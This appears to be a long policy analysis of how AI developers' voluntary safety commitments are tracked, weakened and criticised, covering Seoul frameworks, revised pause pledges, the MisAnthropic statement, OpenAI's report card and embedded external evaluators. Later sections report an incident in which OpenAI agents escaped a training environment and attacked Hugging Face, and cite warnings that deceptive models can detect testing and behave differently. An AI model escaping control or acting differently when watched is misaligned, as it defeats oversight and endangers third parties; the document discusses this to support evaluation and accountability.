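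The researchers want future commitments to state what evidence would show they have been met, to fit each company's role, and to include a public report, for example after six months. Some later commitments improve on one of these points. When the White House obtained promises about AI-generated sexual images in 2024, it gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks to suit the services each runs.

### Who has published the framework promised in Seoul

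The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Two organisations checked this promise and got quite different results because they asked different questions, even though it looks like the easiest one to check.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, launched a Seoul Commitment Tracker that graded the sixteen original signatories. On 19 February it announced that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

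METR records only whether a company has published a framework. On its list from early 2025, ten of the sixteen companies had published one, including Meta and xAI, although xAI's was a draft. The other six had not, which may explain most of The Midas Project's six F grades. The two trackers are consistent, since a company can publish a framework on time but leave out part of what it promised.

By December 2025, NVIDIA was the only further signatory to have published one.

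| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document, but not a full framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

Eight of the twenty signatories still had no full framework ten months after the deadline. When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in mid-2026, Mistral and Z.ai still had none.

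Some of the twelve companies counted as having published a framework may not have delivered what they promised either. At Seoul, they promised a framework "focused on severe risks". Cohere's covers malware and child sexual exploitation, as well as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. These are real problems, but mostly not the catastrophes the summit was about. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework and no conditions for halting development or deployment.

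### How four companies changed their promises to pause

Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so a tracker that checks a promise only once will miss later changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first from September 2023 and four from between February and May 2026. Even a careful rater can fall behind. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, but its grading sheet describes version 3.2 of the policy, from April, instead of version 3.3, which came out in May.

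The most disputed change to Anthropic's policy came in version 3.0, in February 2026, which dropped the 2023 promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still committed Anthropic to safeguards for each dangerous-capability threshold, and METR counted it among the policies with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

Version 3.0 made a pause depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described this as a retreat from a unilateral pause to the "consideration" of one.

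Anthropic also began to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.2, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument should cover ordinary use of a product and theft of the model's weights. For itself, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people make known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to extend protections at least as strong to more uses that could help create new weapons of these kinds. The Future of Life Institute's staff describe the company's own commitments as less ambitious than its recommendations. The separation lets readers see how far Anthropic's plans fall short of what it thinks is needed, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to close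 the gap.

Anthropic also has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026, which seems designed for the new laws. It uses a lower threshold for harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Responsible Scaling Policy covers more extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. A tracker has to record which document contains each promise, because a regulator may be able to enforce one and not the other.

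The institute's reviewers say OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges. The companies' own documents support this to different degrees.

Critics of OpenAI object to a clause in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. In its post announcing the framework, OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The general rules against deploying dangerous models without safeguards remain, so the clause weakens the earlier promise but does not cancel it. Outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had publicly acknowledged an adjustment.

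The reviewers say that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. In February 2025, the company wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless widely used, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That qualification covers the whole framework and, unlike OpenAI's, includes no promise to announce when the company relies on it. "Voided" is a harsh word, but outsiders can do little to hold a company to a promise it may drop because of its rivals without saying so.

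Meta stated plainly in its earlier framework that it would stop development. It replaced that framework in April 2026, and the reviewers judge that it backslid on pausing. The new version has a stricter definition of a critical model. Meta used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now a model can also count as critical if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers. A tracker should record the stricter definition separately from the weaker response, since a single score could hide both changes.

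Yes-or-no tracking would have missed much of this. In December 2025, METR counted both OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having conditions for halting development and deployment, months after each had made its promises depend partly on competitors. The count was accurate, but it could not show how easily a company could escape those conditions.

### Whether rewriting a promise breaks it

The reviewers' charge of "moving goalposts" is strongest when a company relaxes a rule as its models come close to triggering it. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak. People inside and outside the company rely on it because they expect it to hold when stopping becomes difficult, and if the company can rewrite it at that point, it has promised very little. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and others worried that companies would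 each use their rivals' lax standards to justify their own.

The dates don't fully support the blame placed on Anthropic. OpenAI's competitor clause and Google's qualification both appeared in the first half of 2025, months before Anthropic changed its policy. Anthropic may still have influenced Meta, which changed its framework two months later.

Companies can reasonably reply that they wrote the first frameworks before they knew which tests would work or what the safeguards would cost, and that keeping a badly designed rule doesn't make anyone safer. If a test gives false alarms, or a new safeguard works better, the policy should change. The Seoul signatories said from the start that their approaches might evolve.

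Another argument against an unconditional pause concerns competitors. If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from a company with weaker safeguards. On this view, the pause mainly changes which company leads. Defenders of the old promise can reply that a pause also gives everyone more time, puts pressure on rivals and shows governments that the danger is serious. Which side is right depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they would respond to a pause.

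Competition was hardly new evidence, however. Anthropic had rivals in 2023, and the companies in Seoul signed, in each other's presence, the promise not to develop or deploy, without making it depend on competitors. A company that later says the race makes such a promise impossible to keep is admitting either that it misjudged the race or that it never expected to have to bear the consequences of keeping the promise. It owes the public a better explanation than a company whose safeguards have improved.

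A conditional promise like the one Stein-Perlman proposed can still be useful if outsiders can check the condition. A condition about a significant lead is hard to check because a lab's lead depends partly on unreleased models, and the company that wants to continue judges it. Anthropic could improve its condition by saying in advance how it will measure its lead and publishing the result whenever it decides not to pause.

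A company that drops a promise may still do what it promised. Nine months after the change, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. A tracker that records only promises would miss the delay and show Anthropic getting worse. One that records only actions would show restraint, but outsiders also need to know that the delay was Anthropic's own choice and that it made no promise to do the same next time.

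### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest set of promises may be easier to track than the first. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable (*'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

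Two of these promises suit a tracker well because a company either has a board committee for the purpose or doesn't, and it can name its auditor without revealing secrets. The six signatories are also more alike than the sixteen that Wang and colleagues scored, although NVIDIA mainly sells chips and may need different controls.

The promise about internal controls is much harder to check. Every large company has internal controls, but only people with access can tell whether they would stop a dangerous training run or release. An auditor could find out, but the public would learn little if the company kept the report private, and even less if the company chose which questions the auditor could ask. A tracker should record who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may examine, and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. The same questions about access and publication apply to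 the labs' separate pledge that month to let outside evaluators work inside them.

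## How accountability criticism differs from recommendations

When a developer drops a promise, critics can ask the company to restore it or accuse the company of going back on its word. Critics did both after Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute told the company to restore the commitment. In November, the MisAnthropic statement cited the change as evidence that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation for safety.

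| Point of comparison | Recommendation | Accountability criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | What the developer should do next | What the developer did or failed to do |
| Claim | This step would reduce a risk, and the developer can take it | The developer had a duty or made a promise, and broke it |
| Proof needed | Reasons to expect that the step would help | The wording of the duty, evidence of the conduct, and an argument that one violates the other |
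| Remedy | The step itself | An explanation, a correction, a penalty or a loss of trust |
| Audience | People in the company who can take the step | People who can penalise the company, such as regulators, investors, customers and staff |
| Success | The developer takes the step | The developer corrects its conduct or pays a price for it |

The biggest practical difference is that accountability criticism requires more proof. Anyone can recommend an outside audit without showing that the company has done something wrong, but an accuser needs facts about what the company did, and the company may be the only one that has them. Mistakes also hurt an accuser more, because a company can ignore a poor recommendation but can use a mistaken accusation as a reason to dismiss everything else the accuser says.

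### The MisAnthropic statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* makes four charges in three sentences. The signatories say that Anthropic races to build a kind of AI it has itself called dangerous, uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. A short introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says the statement singles out Anthropic because no other company presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

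The charge about racing is the best documented. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* quotes Anthropic's own warning that this might make humans more likely to lose control of AI. Mint reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Amodei did not dispute the technology when CNBC interviewed him on the day of the listing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he said the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen to drive at about 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. The signatories cite no promise by Anthropic to stay out of this race, so they are accusing it of hypocrisy.

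The charge about pledges concerns a promise that Anthropic did drop. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic published the new policy. Exame also reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, discussed the change with *Time* and denied that it was a reversal.

The lobbying charge is partly right. According to Exame, the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act. Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. It publicly supported SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law. The Center says Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

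A draft federal AI safety bill gives the charge more support. Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and the press obtained it in autumn 2026. Critics objected that it would override too much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that Congress should override state law on AI safety only by passing a very strong federal standard, and said that Anthropic would revise the draft to make the states' continuing role clearer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near such a standard. The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to offer Congress weaker terms than it said it wanted. The draft can't establish whether Anthropic did so out of self-interest or because it thought nothing stronger would pass.

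*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture from the Nasdaq stage hours before trading began. But the prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it hard to argue that the company hid the danger from its shareholders.

The statement's four charges support the narrow claim that Anthropic's reputation is better than its conduct. They do not establish the statement's main claim, that Anthropic is not a safe AI company, unless the signatories define a safe company. If any company that might lose control of its models is unsafe, the claim applies to every frontier developer. If "unsafe" means worse than its rivals, the published ratings suggest the opposite, since Anthropic leads the other large developers in most of them.

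#### Who signed, and what they want

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist; the psychologist Steven Pinker; and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also lists three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Most have no inside knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards, although a few, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have worked on AI safety for years. Some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and Mary Rasenberger works for the Authors Guild, which is in disputes over the use of books to train models.

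The Center for AI Safety says the statement has more than 1,000 signatories. Anyone can sign through a form on the website and confirm by email, so the later growth is less informative than the original list. The Center has also described its own role inconsistently. It said in its 18 November release that it had "joined" the coalition, but later described the statement in its newsletter as "led by CAIS". The statement does not name an author, as Exame points out. People who accuse a company of presenting itself misleadingly should be clearer about their own role.

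The coalition's breadth makes the statement harder to dismiss as the work of one faction, and it probably also explains why the statement proposes no remedy. Soares wants the United States and China to set up international supervision of advanced chips so that nobody can race ahead. Guillaume Verdon, who also signed, founded a movement that wants AI development to go faster. They can agree that Anthropic's image is false, but they could hardly agree on what Anthropic should do about it. The statement says only that "we must reject" the company's attempt to amass power. Exame notes that it makes no concrete request to investors, and Tegmark urged them to think twice only in separate comments. By contrast, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing specifically demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

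The statement gave no aim, so nobody can say whether it succeeded. It did not deter investors in general, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest share offering on record. But the statement's organisers could still say they wrote it for lawmakers or for engineers choosing an employer.

Anthropic seems not to have answered the charges one by one. It did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Ten days later, in reply to wider criticism of the company, a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Amodei was more specific at the Nasdaq opening, where he said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. This promise is new but vague, because Anthropic decides when it is confident.

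### The OpenAI Report Card

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a public purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its charitable mission would survive the change. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 27 October.

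A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company on its obligations under the memorandum and the law. The critics behind it had written to Bonta in May 2026 to complain about the board.

| Subject | Condition in the memorandum, as the critics describe it | Evidence they cite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Within a year, add one director who sits only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, making two such directors out of 11 | "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent" |
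| AI safety | Properly staff and resource the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Dissolved safety teams, the Hugging Face attack, and other watchdogs' doubts about the committee | "Removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since" |

The condition on directors is precise enough for anyone to check, and OpenAI met it almost seven weeks early. The critics accept this, but call the appointment a bare minimum and suspect it was timed for public relations. Christiano has a background in AI safety, and OpenAI was facing an uproar over an incident in July, when a swarm of its agents escaped a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The critics may be right about the timing, but that doesn't make the appointment a breach. The better complaint is about the condition itself, because nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards,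 and have to put the mission first on one while investors press for returns on the other. That is a good reason to ask Bonta to demand more, which would be a recommendation to him.

The safety verdict has a weaker connection to the memorandum. Whether a committee has proper staff and resources is a matter of judgement, and the critics say only that OpenAI's record "suggests it might not". They also get some dates wrong in their summary, where they say OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. Their fuller account spreads the dissolutions over roughly two years, and OpenAI disbanded at least two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. The error distracts from a more serious allegation, that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

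The critics also allege a pattern of self-dealing, based on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They say OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after signing the memorandum, and that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. They put Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. If the figures are right, these are serious conflicts of interest. To show that anyone broke a duty, the critics would also need evidence about who took part in the decision and whether the terms were fair to OpenAI.

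OpenAI has maintained since the restructuring that the nonprofit remains in control. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in September 2026 that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI has also asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary and that it has not yet shown that it carried them out.

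### Why a signed condition supports a stronger charge

Critics who rely on a voluntary promise usually have to argue first that the company was obliged to keep it. The company can reply that it reserved the right to revise its policy, that circumstances have changed, or that it received nothing in return for the promise. Anthropic could rewrite its pause commitment on its own, so its critics can only argue about whether doing so was honourable.

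Most of those replies were not available to OpenAI. The memorandum's title describes its terms as conditions of the attorney general's "non-objection", so OpenAI accepted them in exchange for the freedom to restructure and can't change them alone. Critics can also take their case to the attorney general, Bonta, whose job includes enforcing charities' obligations. If they can persuade him that OpenAI broke a condition, they don't have to persuade the whole public that it behaved badly.

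The legal wording also protects the company. The memorandum required one new director, and a company that has done exactly what it signed can call the rest of the complaint a disagreement with the attorney general. Critics can more easily appeal to the spirit of a voluntary promise, because the company made the promise to win public trust. They also don't depend on an official who may have other priorities or be reluctant to admit that he accepted weak terms.

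A voluntary promise can later become legally binding, as safety frameworks have in California. US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long pursued companies that broke their published privacy promises. Anthropic's investors can sue if its prospectus was materially misleading, though the prospectus's blunt warnings would help the company's defence. The accusation that Anthropic exploits a false image of safety could therefore become a legal claim, but a court would ask which statement was false and who relied on it.

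### From criticism to compulsion

Unlike critics, regulators can demand answers that companies can't simply ignore. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, seeking documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. These demands work much like subpoenas. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it. Receiving a demand doesn't mean the FTC has found wrongdoing. The FTC also generally has to keep what it receives confidential, so the public may learn less from the investigation than from a good questionnaire.

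In the European Union, the Commission gained similar powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can request documents and information and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request concerns past conduct, as an accusation does, but the Commission doesn't need proof of a violation to make one. Requests are therefore useful when critics have good grounds for suspicion but no access to internal information.

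Nonprofits can't issue such demands, but they can sue. On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the aim as stopping the development of advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that the plaintiffs call the companies' behaviour "blatantly illegal" and allege that they neither understand their systems nor know how to control them.

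No court has yet upheld these allegations. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that they have the right to sue, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future and would fall on everyone. If the case survives that stage, they may gain access to internal documents that campaigners could not obtain through a scorecard or open letter. They want a court to order what other campaigners can only ask for, and the remedy they seek is more drastic than anything in the Index's recommendations. In the terms of the table above, the lawsuit has the proof requirements of an accusation but a forward-looking remedy.

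To support their case, the plaintiffs quote leading figures at all five companies acknowledging severe threats from AI. This is fair, because a company's own warnings are good evidence that it knew of a danger. But it also gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less.

### What critics gain and lose by accusing

A recommendation gives people inside a company who already agree with it something to take to their colleagues. The company can comply without admitting fault, which makes complying easier. This ease is also a weakness, since a company can get credit for the easiest items without changing its main plans.

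Accusations make it harder for a company to do nothing. A charge of broken promises gives journalists a story and regulators a reason to look into the company, and it may trouble employees who joined because of the promise. But the company may stop answering questionnaires or inviting the critics' colleagues to test its models. An accusation without a remedy also gives the company no clear way to satisfy its critics. If Anthropic's board had wanted to answer the MisAnthropic statement, it could have stopped work on recursive self-improvement, restored the pause commitment, dropped its draft bill, or merely stopped advertising its safety record, which would be by far the easiest option but would not improve safety.

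A company accused of hypocrisy can always close the gap between its words and its conduct by saying less, without changing what it does. Critics can reduce this risk by pairing every accusation with a change in conduct that would resolve it.

Evaluators such as METR could lose their access to unreleased models if they accuse a developer, but many campaign groups never had access, so they have little to lose. When Anthropic found in spring 2026 that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking, it consulted 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, complain that these included no AI accountability organisation, labour union or other civil society group. They blame this partly on the accountability field being new, fragmented and short of money, and do not claim that Anthropic was punishing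 anyone.

Money may matter more than access. The Center for AI Safety argues that organisations working on AI safety hold back from criticising Anthropic because they fear losing grants or jobs. Exame reports that the Center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, told Gizmodo that some organisations privately agreed with the MisAnthropic statement but declined to sign it for such reasons. The Center overstates this when it calls Anthropic's leadership roughly the field's "sole funder", since Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has long been one of the largest funders. The worry is still reasonable, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which the listing made extremely valuable. But fear wasn't the reason for everyone who didn't sign, and the researcher Nathan Lambert said he found the text too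 strong.

Some groups can accuse a company while others propose changes it can agree to. This works only if the company believes that the groups proposing changes will give it credit for making them and that its accusers will notice if it doesn't. A single group can get some of the same effect by making a specific request with a deadline and accusing the company only after the deadline has passed.

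### Documents that do both

When the Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024, Max Tegmark told *IEEE Spectrum* that its purpose was "not to shame anybody" but to give companies an incentive to improve. He compared it to the *U.S. News* university rankings, which universities may dislike but try to climb. The article, quoted in the DeepLearning.AI forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, reported that Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed.

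Tegmark was probably sincere, but shame is part of how such a ranking works. A university tries to climb the table because a low rank embarrasses it in front of applicants and donors, and an F embarrasses an AI company in front of its customers. The main difference from an accusation is that a company can improve its grade. It can see the indicators, change a policy and do better in the next edition, but a company accused of breaking a promise in February cannot go back and keep it. An F also requires less proof than a charge of misconduct, since a company can get one by publishing nothing.

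The 2026 edition pairs its charge of "moving goalposts" with requests for corrective action, at least for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Including both seems better than including only one, because the company can see why the request matters and how to resolve the criticism.

Tegmark later signed the MisAnthropic statement, so he chairs the organisation that ranks Anthropic first while saying publicly that the company isn't safe. These positions are consistent, because the best company in a dangerous industry may still be dangerous, and outside reviewers assign the Index's grades. But his signature makes it harder to tell companies that the Index isn't meant to shame them, and Anthropic's staff may wonder whether answering next year's questionnaire will help them.

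### How developers answer their critics

Developers often answer an accusation with a list of good deeds. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, set out nine complaints about Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals, the end of its unilateral pause commitment, and the leaked bill. Amodei replied directly and at length. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he cited Anthropic's support for SB 53, its aggressive filters on biology, the delayed release of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these decisions. They show that the company sometimes accepts losses for the sake of safety or policy, but they don't address the complaint about the bill. Calvin got a much fuller reply than the MisAnthropic signatories, perhaps because each of his complaints was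 about something specific that Anthropic had done.

A company can also adopt its critics' cause. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and called for a pause, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI responded by calling for regulation and independent testing. The Associated Press reported that the companies saw an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders before selling shares, and that experts thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as military uses of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, correctly, that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Companies can benefit from proposals they sincerely believe in, so the useful test is whether they still support a proposal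 once it becomes a bill that would constrain them.

Appointing someone who shares the critics' concerns, as OpenAI did with Christiano, is harder to judge from outside. It can bring an independent voice to the board or make the existing board look more independent than it is. Outsiders could more easily tell which had happened if OpenAI published how its directors vote on safety decisions.

OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas are the most confrontational example. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. On 10 October 2025 Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home during dinner. He said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and documents about SB 53, which Encode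 was then supporting. He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics and to suggest that Musk was behind all of them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side in the case. He said OpenAI therefore wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk, and he called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode denied that Musk was behind its work.

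Kwon's explanation could justify questions about Encode's funding and its contacts with Musk, but it is a much less convincing reason to demand documents about a state bill. Even a subpoena with a legitimate purpose can require a lot of time and legal fees from a small nonprofit, and other groups will notice. The dispute also hurt OpenAI by spreading to its own staff. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

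## How one demand fared: independent evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, but the terms were much narrower than its chief executive had promised. Anthropic made the promise first and soon named an evaluator, but much less is public about its terms.

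### Why outsiders wanted to get inside

Until recently, outside organisations mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, the version about to be released, and worked under restrictive contracts. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such approval as normal practice, meant to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. The contract excerpts OpenAI published with it treat even the contract's terms as confidential.

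Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff use it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. And some models can tell when someone is testing them. In May, Apollo Research (2026) had warned that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in a test and behave differently afterwards.

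Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as its example. The attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo stood to gain work from this argument, but the timing of the attack supports it. It is less certain that outsiders on the premises would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff were there and did not. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers believe outsiders would have prevented it.

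Labs object that an evaluator would see their trade secrets. Apollo Research answered that a third party can examine the sensitive records and report only its conclusion. It can also use its expertise in detecting scheming at several labs as that expertise grows, since labs don't compete on that skill.

After the attack, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Reuters reported that the investigation was meant to last two days but grew to six, spread over three visits. The investigators noticed gaps in their data and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so a two-day investigation would have relied on the incomplete set. Six days was still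 short for so much material, and according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, although the company had no veto. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about the text.

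### The pledges and the conditions

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to embed outside evaluators. He wanted the evaluators to have "employee-like access" and to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). He also said they should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

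Neither man's phrase settled which employee he had in mind, and a lab's head of safety can see far more than a new recruit. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to fill in such details in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to examine models, serious incidents, and the companies' practices in training, deployment and oversight, under five conditions:

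1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, have full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and offer no payment or reward that depends on the findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with deep technical expertise, covering a range of priority risks. They encourage evaluators to share where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
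3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak promptly and freely to the board, and let them publish findings and evidence. Redaction has a time limit and may only protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering findings. Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to continue whatever they find.
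5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including systems, data, tools, physical spaces and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. The only exceptions protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who both graded companies for the AI Safety Index. By October, Reuters had counted more than 200 names. The letter is much more precise than the pledges, but it has no deadline and doesn't specify who decides whether a company has met a condition. The exception for intellectual property is probably its biggest loophole, because a lab can plausibly claim that almost any detail of how it trains a model is intellectual property, including the details an outsider would need to judge a risk.

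Some of the signatories work for organisations that could expect to become evaluators. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and two of his colleagues signed in a personal capacity, as did Charles Foster of METR. People in their position know better than most where access falls short, but they also want access, which gives them a reason to accept less than they asked for.

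Twelve days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that a developer make specific claims about safety, that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, and that the public get a report. Apollo based many of its principles on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and described them as a minimal starting point. It warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

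Testing a set of claims gives evaluators a clear question and makes it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome answer as irrelevant. But it matters who chooses the claims, because an evaluator who tests three agreed claims may find nothing wrong with any of them while the problem lies elsewhere in the company.

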